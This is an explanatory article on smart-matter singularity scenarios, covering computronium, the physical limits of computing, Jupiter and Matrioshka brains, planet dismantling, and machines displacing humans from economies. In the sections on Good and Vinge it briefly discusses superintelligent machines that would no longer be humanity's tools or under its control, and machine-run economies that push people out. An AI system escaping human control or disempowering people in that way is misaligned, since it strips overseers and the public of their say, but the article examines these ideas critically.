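# Smart-matter singularity scenarios: computronium and the displacement of human-run economies by machines

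## The scenario in outline, and the ideas it rests on

A smart-matter singularity is a hypothetical future in which machine intelligences turn planets into computers and run an economy that has little use for people. "Smart matter" means any material with computing built into its structure. The extreme case is computronium, matter arranged to do as much computation as its mass and energy supply allow. In the usual version of the scenario, AI systems become good enough to design their own successors, and then to run mines and factories without human help. The factories build more factories. They mine small bodies first, where gravity is weak, then the Moon and Mars, and send the material into orbit around the Sun as a cloud of solar-powered processors. Inside that cloud, companies made of software trade with one another faster than any person can follow. The remaining people own little and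 have nothing to sell that the machines would buy.

The novelist Charles Stross gives the fullest fictional version in *Accelerando* (2005). He places the singularity, the point after which machine intelligence changes the world too fast for earlier forecasts to hold, at one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) for every gram of matter in the solar system. His hero, Manfred Macx, wants to get there by dismantling the Moon and Mars. "If it isn't thinking, it isn't working," Macx says of the planets. Warren Ellis Ltd's *Morning Computer Making the Moon Compute* reprints his speech beside a real-world claim that enough new hardware would make the Moon a planet-scale supercomputer.

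### Five claims that come apart

The scenario joins five claims:

1. Matter can compute far more densely than it does now.
2. Industry can take planets apart and turn the pieces into computers.
3. The process can run fast, in decades and not in thousands of years.
4. Some agent, whether a company, a state or a machine, would want to do it and would be able to go ahead.
5. People would lose their place in the economy.

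The scenario rests on ideas that call for quite different kinds of evidence. Physicists can bound how much a gram of matter can compute, and engineers can calculate the energy needed to lift a planet's mass out of its own gravity. How fast the change would happen depends on growth rates. Nobody has an equation for what a future agent would want, and economists disagree about what would happen to people.

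The claims are also separable, and writers have combined them in very different ways. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), described taking Jupiter apart to make living space, with no computers except any the habitat needed. The statistician I. J. Good, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), expected intelligent machines to design cheap robots that would put people out of work, but his scenario did not involve dismantling planets. The economist Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, imagined billions of machine workers housed in skyscrapers on Earth.

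Hanson's version matters most for anyone alive today because it is physically much less demanding. Wages could collapse without anyone dismantling a planet, if software and robots running on fairly ordinary chips in ordinary buildings did most jobs for less than a person can live on. Dyson's builders do dismantle a planet, but for the benefit of their own growing population, and nothing in his argument requires them to lose their jobs, property or governments.

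Even the two engineering claims are distinct. In *Matrioshka Brains*, the programmer Robert Bradbury (1999) described a computer the size of a planetary system, made of nested shells around a star, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. The design extrapolates separately to two limits, the mass and energy of a solar system and how well engineers can assemble material atom by atom. Engineers could master atomic assembly without ever leaving Earth, or they could build shells around a star using mediocre chips.

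The scenario combines five claims, so it is less likely than any one of them. A reader who gives each claim a 70 percent chance, assuming the claims before it are true, should give the whole scenario about a 17 percent chance. The 70 percent figure is only an illustration, and the claims are related. Cheap self-copying factories, for instance, would make both the speed and the job losses more likely. Still, the arithmetic is a reason to distrust any argument that proves one claim and assumes the rest.

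### Dyson, Kardashev and doubling times

Dyson wanted to work out where to look for aliens. He started from the idea that supplies of matter and energy limit how far a technical species can expand. For a solar system like ours, he set those limits at the mass of Jupiter and the whole output of the Sun, about 4 × 10^26 watts. Humanity in 1960 used roughly 10^13 watts, by what he called a generous estimate.

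Dyson then checked whether using that much was absurd. Growth of 1 percent a year multiplies an industry by 10^12 in about 3,000 years, a very short time in the life of a star. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would need about 10^37 joules, as much as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a layer two to three metres thick, enough for a habitat and the machinery to run it. Because these figures were compatible, Dyson expected population pressure to drive an intelligent species, barring accidents, to surround its star within a few thousand years of industrialising. He proposed that astronomers look for the waste heat in the infrared, but added that he was not predicting this outcome for our own solar system.

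*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) notes that a rigid shell would be unstable, so the structure has to be a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors in orbit. A weaker part of Dyson's argument is his assumption that a population keeps growing until it hits its resource limits, since a species might stop growing first. The smart-matter scenario replaces his crowded population with machines that seek more computing power, but it still has to explain why they would seek it.

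Four years after Dyson, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted possible civilizations by the power they command. Ćirković (2016) quotes the original definitions. Type I was a civilization near the level of the Earth at the time, at 4 × 10^12 watts. Type II uses the output of its star, 4 × 10^26 watts, and Type III the output of its galaxy, 4 × 10^37 watts. Most later writers have redefined Type I as a civilization that uses the energy resources of its whole planet, and Carl Sagan filled in the gaps with a sliding scale on which each tenfold rise in power adds 0.1:

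K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, with P in watts.

Ćirković puts humanity at type 0.72 on that scale, based on its power use of 1.77 × 10^13 watts in 2012. The smart-matter scenario ends a little above type 2. Kardashev meant his types to help astronomers decide what signals to look for, and the existence of a Type II category is not evidence that any civilization will ever reach it.

How long would the climb take? That depends on exponential growth, which means growth by the same percentage in every period. The handiest way to describe it is the doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. For modest rates it is about 70 divided by the yearly percentage, so 1 percent growth gives a doubling time of 70 years. To get from the human energy use of 2012 to the full output of the Sun takes about 44 doublings:

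| Doubling time | Time for 44 doublings |
|---|---|
| 70 years (1 percent a year) | about 3,100 years |
| 10 years | 440 years |
| 1 year | 44 years |

The top row roughly matches Dyson's 3,000 years. *Accelerando* plays out within the twenty-first century, and fitting 44 doublings into a hundred years would require energy use to double about every two years and three months. Most of the difference between the two timescales therefore comes from how fast energy use doubles.

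History gives limited help in choosing the growth rate. From Dyson's round figure for 1960 to the 2012 value, energy use grew by about 1.1 percent a year, close to the rate he assumed. His 1960 figure was on the high side, so the true rate was probably higher. But this record covers only about fifty years, while his extrapolation covers three thousand, and world energy use never came close to doubling in two years during that period.

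### Good, Vinge and minds as software

The reason to expect much faster growth comes from another idea, that machines could improve machines. In his 1962 essay, Good proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then scaling it up to that of a human baby at many times the expense. He thought that reaching the level of "the baby Newton" would then cost only a little more. People would educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning faster than ever before, and guessed that it would come in 1978.

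Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

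Good's argument shows that better machines would follow, but not how quickly, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. AI companies that use AI in their own research have begun to produce evidence on this point. Good's proviso about docility has also become a large subject of its own.

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) drew darker conclusions about the kind of machine Good described. It would not be humanity's tool, he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He called its arrival the Singularity and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought that nobody could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a government which forbids it leaves it to a rival. Good, writing thirty years earlier, had imagined the American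 and Soviet machines meeting at a summit and deciding to merge, and had wanted a single machine under the United Nations. Vinge's picture of rivalry looks more realistic, but "if it can happen, it will" is a very strong conclusion to draw from competition alone, since governments do sometimes restrain themselves.

Vinge described how his prediction could fail. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain within ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more than generally believed, which could have left the computers of the time ten orders of magnitude short. If the minority was right, he wrote, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s and the singularity would never come. Computing power kept growing well past those years, which counts somewhat in his favour, although fast hardware alone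 is not enough to produce a mind.

Vinge's claim in his essay that our old models fail at the Singularity is hard to reconcile with the smart-matter scenario. If they all fail, nobody can say whether the world afterwards has wages, owners or Dyson swarms. To describe a machine economy at all, a writer has to assume that physics and at least some economics still apply.

By now the two lines of thought have merged. Curtis and colleagues report on a June 2025 meeting at MIT where about 25 researchers combined Dyson's swarm with Good's ultraintelligent machine and discussed how astronomers might detect a mind that runs on the energy around a giant black hole. The researchers were interested in aliens and did not consider human employment.

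The scenario also relies on the idea of an upload, a human mind that runs as software on a computer that emulates its brain. Hanson calls such a mind an "em". Nobody has made one. Stross's hero thinks uploading is a better use of money than sending astronauts to Mars. Uploads matter to the economic argument because they make it unclear who counts as "people". An upload remembers a human childhood, but its owner can copy it like any other program, and it can work for little more than the cost of its hardware and electricity. If uploads count as people, people might do very well in a solar system made of computronium, but biological humans would still have to compete with workers that don't need food.

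### Four roles people could lose

In a human-run economy, people trade, work, own and govern, while in a machine economy machines fill those four roles and could continue without people. The phrase "lose their economic place" conflates the four roles, but a person can lose one and keep the others. Retired shareholders, for example, have no job but live comfortably on what they own.

Traders and managers would stop deciding what to buy, sell and make if markets became too fast or complicated for human judgment to add anything, though they could stay rich.

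Once a machine does a job for less than the subsistence wage, which just covers what a person needs to stay alive, no worker can win the job back by accepting lower pay. Vinge expected automation to move into increasingly higher-level jobs as the Singularity approached, until the old predictions of "true technological unemployment" came true.

People who own shares in a company that replaces its staff with machines may get richer as a result, whatever their skills, so a story in which people end up with nothing needs an explanation of how they lose their property. Stross suggests one. Macx creates a web of companies in which each company's president, secretary, chair and shareholders are all other companies, under rules written in a programming language. A lawyer who telephones to find a human director learns that there isn't one.

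Citizens have votes, rights and a claim on the state. If their votes still count, they can make up for the loss of everything else by taxing the machine companies and paying everyone an income. But governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and workers, and a government that relies on machines would need them much less. Vinge reports a remark by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler that, with such technology, governments might decide they no longer need citizens.

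### AI in October 2026

October 2026 falls inside Vinge's window and 48 years after Good's date of 1978. AI systems are now strong at writing software and at mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, and AI companies increasingly use them in the research that produces the next systems. This is a partial version of the loop Good described, with people still involved. Physical industry has no comparable loop. No factory makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials, and the chips and power plants that AI runs on come from long supply chains that employ many people.

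## Computronium and the physical limits of computing matter

The claim that matter can compute far more densely than it does now is the one of the five that physics can do most to settle. Physicists have calculated limits on how fast a given mass can compute, how much information it can store and how little heat it can give off. Existing hardware is so far from these limits that the claim is almost certainly true to some degree. It is harder to judge how much of the gap engineers could ever close.

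### Where the word comes from

In 1991 Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, computer scientists at MIT, published a paper on what they called "programmable matter". They imagined a great number of tiny processors filling a volume of space like the atoms in a crystal, each exchanging signals only with its nearest neighbours. Bourgeois, Piranda and colleagues quote Toffoli's definition in *Programmable matter as a cyber-physical conjugation*. It describes a computer architecture designed for "the most efficient use of this matter as a computational medium".

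The links are local because no signal travels faster than light, so long wires add delay as well as taking up space. Margolus (1993) claimed in *CAM-8* that only a format that copies the locality of physical laws can reach the highest density of computation those laws allow. The mathematical model for such a machine is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell updates its state by the same fixed rule, using only information from nearby. Programmers of such a machine have to lay out every problem in space so that pieces that need each other's results sit close together.

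Toffoli and Margolus also built a machine, CAM-8, which Toffoli (2021) describes in his curriculum vitae as an embodiment of programmable matter. The prototype contained about as much hardware as a cheap workstation of the time, with a 25 MHz clock, and updated some 3 billion one-bit cells per second. According to Margolus, it matched the best supercomputers on this kind of problem. Its arrangement of matter was close to ideal on physical grounds, but it found few users. In *Crystalline Computation* (1998), Margolus recalls that the fluid simulations it did best turned out to be less useful than people had hoped. Most researchers also had access to conventional supercomputers, which were a thousand times less cost-effective but came with familiar software.

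Margolus used the word in the same essay, spelling it "computeronium". He expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be crystals of identical elements, because these are easier to design, build and test. With elements the size of molecules, he wrote, a small chunk would outdo all the computers then in the world combined. The journal *Science* had already used "computronium" in a headline in August 1991. When someone on a futurist mailing list asked Eugene Leitl in November 1998 whether he had coined the word, Leitl (1998) replied by quoting Margolus's passage.

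Futurists then dropped the crystal from the definition, and the word came to usually mean the best computer for a given mass. The *Computronium* entry in the fiction project Orion's Arm uses a broader definition that counts any matter that supports computation, including the roughly 1.5 kilograms of a human brain. The novelist Rudy Rucker has argued that ordinary matter already computes. The physical limits are most useful for the usual definition.

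### Smart matter, catoms and fog

At Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in the 1990s, Tad Hogg and Bernardo Huberman used "smart matter" to mean materials full of small sensors, processors and actuators. The processors were there to control the material, for example by keeping an unstable structure steady. In one of their schemes, the control programs traded with one another for the power to push on the material, a forerunner of the software markets in *Accelerando*.

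Roboticists now use "programmable matter" to mean things that change shape. Gilpin and Rus (2010), in *From Self-Assembly to Self-Disassembly*, apply the term to objects whose shape, stiffness or optical properties a user could program on demand. The best-known project is claytronics, which began at Carnegie Mellon University and aims to make solid objects out of huge numbers of tiny robots called catoms. Ball (2014), in *programmable matter kicks off*, describes the early prototypes as squat cylinders 44 millimetres across that crawled around each other by switching electromagnets on and off. The team later made catoms smaller than a millimetre, which could stick together and communicate but not yet move.

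Controlling catoms is also difficult. Bourgeois and colleagues explain that a catom has too little memory to store a list of a million positions, so it can't carry a detailed plan of the object it belongs to. Toffoli told Communications of the ACM that he doubted that such a large group of robots could direct itself, and said that companies building massively parallel computers in the 1990s had failed because they misunderstood the same problem. The most ambitious related idea is utility fog, which J. Storrs Hall proposed in the early 1990s as a cloud of microscopic robots that link arms to become a chair or a wall.

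In all of these systems, the computing serves sensing or movement. A block of computronium could sit still and do nothing observable except get hot. Better catoms would therefore be weak evidence that anyone can make computronium.

### The cost of erasing a bit

A computer has to use "parts available in our actual physical universe", as the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer (1991) put it. His best-known result, the Landauer limit, is the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit:

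E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd outlines why erasing computer memory normally produces heat. The basic laws of physics are one-to-one, meaning that different starting states lead to different final states. If a computer resets a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before, the difference between an old 0 and an old 1 has to survive somewhere else. It normally ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

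Landauer showed that only logical steps that lose information must release at least this much heat. John von Neumann had guessed in the 1950s that every step must. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output can work out the input, and the gate need not produce any heat. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, so the gate loses information and must release heat.

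The minimum energy needed to erase information falls with temperature. At 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of empty space, it is a hundredth of what it is in a warm room. Refrigerating a computer below the temperature of its surroundings saves no energy overall, because pumping out the heat takes at least as much energy as the cold saves.

### How fast a joule can compute

To compute, a machine has to pass from one state to another that is clearly distinct from it, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for the change. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that this time depends on the system's average energy E, measured from the lowest energy it can have:

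t ≥ h / 4E

where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

A quantum state is a sum of components, each oscillating at a frequency proportional to its energy. The new state is fully distinct from the old one when their overlap is zero, which happens once the components are far enough out of step to cancel. They drift out of step slowly if the average energy is low. Margolus and Levitin wrote the overlap as a weighted sum of cosines and sines and applied the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for all x ≥ 0. When the overlap is zero, the sine terms sum to zero, leaving 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, which rearranges to the bound t ≥ h/4E.

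One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10^33 changes of state per second. This limit is for a system that flips back and forth between two states. Books and papers also give half that figure, 3 × 10^33, which is the limit for a long sequence of different states and is closer to a real computation. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total rate, since each processor slows down in proportion.

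Lloyd points out that small quantum computers already flip single bits as fast as the energy of the interaction allows. Larger machines probably cannot reach this bound. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that can reach it, and excludes any whose noise gives some probability to each of its possible states. A large, warm computer would roughly fit that description. Theorists have also proposed quantum schemes that would get around the bound, so it is firmer as a limit on how fast states change than on all conceivable computing.

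### How much a kilogram can remember

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information fits inside a sphere:

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

R is the radius of the sphere, E is the total energy inside it, including the energy of its mass, c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, which has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

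Only a black hole reaches the Bekenstein bound, and a kilogram of matter that fills a litre is far too diffuse to be one. Crushing it into a black hole would not help, because the bound falls as the radius R shrinks. Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres and hold only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about five petabytes, which a few racks of ordinary disks can store. It would also evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. For matter that still fills a litre, he uses ordinary thermodynamics to calculate a limit of about 2 × 10^31 bits, which is much lower than Bekenstein's.

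### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd combined the limits on speed and memory in a thought experiment about an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules. The Margolus-Levitin bound, which the later review *Molecular Electronics* gives as 4mc²/h, then allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

To reach this number, the laptop has to turn all its matter into energy, about as much as a 20-megaton bomb releases, and keep that energy in a litre at 590 million kelvins. Lloyd compares the contents of its memory to "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang", though futurists often quote the number as if it described a very good computer. The radiation would press outwards about a thousand times as hard as the gas at the centre of the Sun. Even if only one operation in 10^10 went wrong, removing the errors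 would take a flow of 4 × 10^26 watts through the machine, equal to the entire output of the Sun. Lloyd warned that nobody may ever reach the limits he calculated, and thought packaging alone made this one unlikely.

Lloyd's estimate for matter that stays solid is quoted much less often. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the electrical and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic, each bit could change about 10^15 times a second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second. This is a far better figure for computronium, although it doesn't account for getting data in and out. Lloyd gives the example of a memory of 10^23 bits with a connection that carries 10^12 bits per second. He says that going through all of it would take about 10,000 years, but dividing the two figures gives about 3,000 years for a single pass.

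If each of the solid kilogram's 10^40 operations per second erased one bit at room temperature, it would also give off 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, well over a hundred times the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Matter can compute near that rate only if almost none of its operations erase bits.

### A current chip against the Landauer limit

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that many data centres use in 2026, has a rated power of about 1,000 watts and a peak speed of about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Dividing the power by the speed gives 2.2 × 10^-13 joules per operation, which is 77 million times the Landauer limit for one bit.

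But one operation on this chip is a multiplication or an addition, and it erases many bits. The circuits that do it contain hundreds of logic gates, most of which discard about a bit each time they work, and the chip also overwrites the registers that hold intermediate results. A round figure of 1,000 erasures per operation seems fair for conventional logic, though it is an assumption and the answer depends on it:

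| Bit erasures assumed per operation | Landauer minimum per operation | The chip uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10^-21 J | 77 million times as much |
| 100 | 2.9 × 10^-19 J | 770,000 times as much |
| 1,000 | 2.9 × 10^-18 J | 77,000 times as much |
| 10,000 | 2.9 × 10^-17 J | 7,700 times as much |

A newer chip with three times the efficiency would change these ratios by a factor of three, which hardly matters on this scale.

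Even 77,000 overestimates how much conventional designs could improve. If a switch uses barely more than kT ln 2, the random thermal motion of its own atoms will often flip it. The chance of an accidental flip falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. A chip like the B200 performs about 4.5 × 10^18 bit-level operations per second if each arithmetic operation involves 1,000 of them. Limiting it to about one accidental flip a month requires an E of nearly 60 kT, or about 80 times the Landauer limit, and ordinary logic dissipates that energy at every step. This leaves room for about a thousandfold improvement.

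### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing would avoid this energy loss by never discarding information. It uses gates with as many outputs as inputs, such as the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two. Because the gate also returns those two inputs, no information is lost, and a second pass through the same gate restores the starting state. Toffoli gates alone can carry out any computation.

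A long calculation fills the memory with intermediate results, and clearing them would be erasure. The IBM physicist Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973. His machine keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs all its steps backwards to undo the intermediate results. It needs extra memory and about twice as many steps, but in the end it only has to erase information the user no longer wants. The gate draws energy from a store such as a battery and then returns it.

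Reversible circuits have to run slowly. In the usual electronic version, the power supply moves charge into a circuit gradually and then draws it back, and the slower the movement, the less energy turns into heat. The loss per operation falls roughly in proportion to the speed. At a tenth of the speed, each part loses a tenth as much energy per operation and does a tenth as many operations, so it gives off a hundredth of the heat. A machine that can get rid of only a fixed amount of heat can then have a hundred times as many parts, which together do ten times the original work. Reversible computing is therefore important to the smart-matter scenario because it lets a machine compute more by adding matter, even when it can't get more power. However, transistors leak a little current even when idle, and below a certain speed the leakage outweighs the savings.

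Correcting errors also requires energy, even in a reversible machine. The machine has to detect and expel errors, and each expelled bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat. With 1,000 watts available for this at room temperature, Lloyd's solid kilogram could expel at most about 3.5 × 10^23 bits per second. At 10^40 operations per second, it could therefore make no more than one error in about 3 × 10^16 operations.

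Engineers have built only modest reversible hardware so far. Lloyd reported in 2000 that electronic circuits based on reversible logic gave off considerably less heat than conventional ones. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing tested a silicon chip that recovers part of the energy its circuits use. The AI chips that data centres buy in 2026 still use conventional logic, and nobody has made a large reversible processor that beats them at useful work. The physics looks sound, but engineers do not yet know whether leakage, errors and power-supply losses would cancel out the savings.

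### Heat and data movement come first

The quantum speed limit does not constrain today's hardware. The B200 chip uses about 5 × 10^-7 joules per clock cycle. By the Margolus-Levitin bound, that much energy would permit 3 × 10^27 changes of state per second, nearly a billion times as many as the chip makes.

Data movement, however, already slows the chip down. The chip can fetch about 8 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, so it has to perform more than 500 operations on each byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. A language model writing text for one user needs only about two operations for each byte of the model fetched, which would leave the chip at less than 1 percent of its peak speed. Operators get around this by serving many users at once. Margolus's lattice would reduce data movement by putting memory and logic in the same place, but only for problems that can be laid out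 with mostly local connections. In any design, signals still take time to travel. In Lloyd's laptop, a bit could flip about 10^10 times while a signal crossed the ten centimetres from one side to the other.

Heat is the first limit on a solid block of computing matter. The B200's silicon covers about 16 square centimetres and gives off roughly 60 watts per square centimetre. A cube ten centimetres on a side, made of a thousand layers of this silicon each a tenth of a millimetre thick, would produce about 6 million watts. Each square centimetre of its surface would have to shed more heat than the same area of the Sun's surface does. A larger cube would be even harder to cool, because doubling the width multiplies the heat by eight and the surface area by only four. *Crystalline Computation* gives this as a reason to build three-dimensional machines from reversible elements. With the thousandfold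 reduction in energy use that conventional logic might still achieve, the ten-centimetre cube would give off 6,000 or 7,000 watts, which liquid cooling could probably handle.

Engineers can avoid the heat problem by spreading the chips out, as data centres do, but then the energy supply limits how many they can run. A billion B200s would draw a terawatt, more than a quarter of the electricity the world generates.

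How much computers can still improve depends heavily on which physical limit they are measured against. In the speed comparisons below, the chip and its cooler together weigh about a kilogram, and each arithmetic operation counts as 1,000 bit-level operations.

| Ceiling | Quantity compared | Room for improvement over 2026 hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional logic with about one accidental flip a month | Energy per operation | about 1,000 times |
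| Landauer limit, 1,000 erasures per operation | Energy per operation | about 77,000 times |
| One bit per atomic nucleus | Bits stored per kilogram | up to 10^10 times, against the largest solid-state drives |
| Lloyd's solid kilogram | Operations per second per kilogram | about 10^21 times |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | Operations per second per kilogram | about 10^32 times |

The top row is the safest guide to what better versions of existing technology might do. Going far beyond the Landauer row requires reversible computing on a scale that nobody has demonstrated, and the last two rows assume control over single nuclei or over a fireball. The scenario doesn't require any of these capabilities. A B200 already far exceeds Stross's threshold of 1 MIPS per gram, which is demanding only because it is an average over the mass of the whole solar system.

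## Taking planets apart to build a computer around the Sun

If a computer is as heavy as a planet, its own weight can crush the material at its centre, and its heat can leave only through the surface. Proposed designs either keep the machine compact and very cold or spread it in a thin cloud around the Sun, where power is plentiful. Both kinds need far more material than ordinary mining could supply, so the proposals usually include a plan for taking a planet apart.

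### Jupiter brains

Futurists call a compact computer of this kind a Jupiter brain. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Anders Sandberg (1999) designed one called Zeus, a nearly solid ball of diamond with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. He estimated that it could not be much larger, because at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres the bonds between carbon atoms would give way under the ball's own weight.

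Most of Zeus's volume is wiring. In Sandberg's design, each processor is 0.3 millimetres across, the distance light travels in the picosecond a switch takes to flip. Each processor has about a hundred links, and one link in a hundred goes to a distant part of the ball. The long links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors, which form a layer 1,350 metres thick around a core of optical cable. Sandberg counts 5 × 10^37 processors, but the dimensions he gives leave room for only about 5 × 10^28.

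Zeus runs at 4 kelvins, one degree warmer than the space around it. At that temperature the whole surface can radiate only 10^10 watts, about the output of ten large power stations. That is enough power for 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures per second, roughly 5,000 for each processor (using the lower count). But each processor switches up to 10^12 times per second, so nearly every step has to be reversible. Light takes 0.03 seconds to travel from the centre to the surface, long enough for a switch to flip 30 billion times, so distant parts of Zeus would work more like separate computers on a slow network than one machine.

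Sandberg also sketched Uranos, a Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It runs at 395 kelvins and can erase about 8 × 10^45 bits per second, some 3 × 10^13 times as many as Zeus. But a signal between distant parts of it takes 11 minutes on average.

### The Matrioshka brain

Robert Bradbury's 1997 proposal, the Matrioshka brain, spreads the machine over several nested shells. Each can run on waste heat from the shell inside it because that inner shell is still much hotter than empty space, and the last shell radiates at little more than the temperature of space. According to a mailing-list post from that time, *Reversible computing & MBrains*, each shell orbits as close to the star as it can without melting, because shorter distances reduce signal delays. The shells would therefore need different materials, with heat-resistant ones such as titanium carbide near the star.

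A shell that absorbs all of the Sun's light has to radiate the same power away, so its temperature determines its size. The table uses Bradbury's assumed mass for collectors and radiators, about one kilogram per square metre. One AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

| Shell temperature | Distance from the Sun | Time for light to cross the shell | Mass of the shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 AU | 2.6 minutes | a tenth of the Moon |
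| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 29 minutes | 2.5 Mercurys |
| 100 K | 15 AU | 4.3 hours | 11 Earths |
| 30 K | 170 AU | 2 days | 4.4 Jupiters |
| 10 K | 1,500 AU | 18 days | 350 Jupiters |

Sandberg estimates that the solar system outside the Sun has about 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms of matter heavier than helium, or 28 Earth masses. That would be enough for the first three rows. The 30-kelvin shell would need almost fifty times as much, so a Matrioshka brain in the solar system could not cool its waste heat nearly to the temperature of space unless engineers could make radiators far thinner. In *Planetary Dismantlement*, Bradbury (1999) called the mass of the radiators, not of the computers, the "killer" for his design. He thought that Mercury or the Moon alone had enough mass for computers that could use all of the Sun's power.

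### Why extra shells add no computation

Reusing waste heat sounds like an obvious gain. The astronomer Jason Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, showed that for an ideal computer it gains nothing. A computer at the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing a bit can cost, pays a price per bit that rises with its temperature. A hot inner shell therefore gets fewer erasures out of each joule than a cold outer one would. For a star with light output L and surface temperature T*, a shell at temperature T can erase at most

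r = (4L / 3k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T*) bits per second.

The factor of 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries away more entropy, or disorder, than the same amount of energy in ordinary heat flow. For a shell at 300 kelvins around the Sun, the formula gives about 1.7 × 10^47 bits per second.

With two shells, an inner one at T₁ and an outer one at T₂, the inner shell contributes 1/T₁ − 1/T* and the outer shell contributes 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. Their sum is 1/T₂ − 1/T*, which the outer shell could have contributed alone. This is because each erased bit adds a fixed amount of entropy, and the total entropy the star's light can carry away depends only on its starting and final temperatures. If the engines that turn light into power are imperfect, the two shells together compute less than the outer shell could alone.

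Wright also found that computation grows only as the fourth root of mass, so doubling the computation takes sixteen times as much material. Until builders have enough collectors to catch most of the starlight, they do best to put each new one as close to the star as it can survive. Bradbury had told a reader in December 1999 that larger brains bring diminishing returns, and described his own paper as more a collection of notes than a formal presentation.

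According to Wright, nesting shells helps only if the computers work far above the Landauer limit, as all present-day chips do. The energy per operation then no longer depends on temperature, so the computers benefit from any extra power, including power from using the same energy a second time. The five shells in the table would together supply about 3.6 times the Sun's output, while a single shell can never supply more than the Sun gives off. Much of the gain requires little extra mass. Putting a 1,000-kelvin shell inside a 300-kelvin one raises the usable power from 0.95 to 1.5 times the Sun's output and adds less than 1 percent to the mass, although the inner shell would need electronics that work at a temperature where silicon chips fail.

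The Dyson Minds researchers considered giant black holes as well as stars as power sources. Sandberg mentions that the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested using black holes for cooling, since one with the mass of the Sun is colder than a ten-millionth of a kelvin. In Wright's formula, a lower temperature always means more computation. But a black hole cools well only while nothing falls into it, and the energy around a giant one comes mostly from matter falling in, so the same black hole could hardly provide both power and cooling.

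### The energy to disperse a planet

To take a planet apart, a builder has to lift every piece of it out of the gravity of whatever remains. If the planet has uniform density, mass M and radius R, and the builder peels it in thin layers from the outside, the energy for all the layers adds up to

U = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which makes a convenient unit for the result.

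| Body | Energy to disperse it | Time for the Sun to give off that energy |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.2 × 10^29 J | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10^30 J | 1.3 hours |
| Mars | 4.9 × 10^30 J | 3.6 hours |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10^32 J | a week |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10^36 J | 170 years |

Real planets are denser towards the centre and take somewhat more energy to dismantle. These are also minimum figures, which assume machinery that wastes no energy and can use the Sun's entire output. Still, they show that energy is no obstacle in principle. Dyson's figure of 10^37 joules for Jupiter, which included rearranging the pieces, is about five times the minimum.

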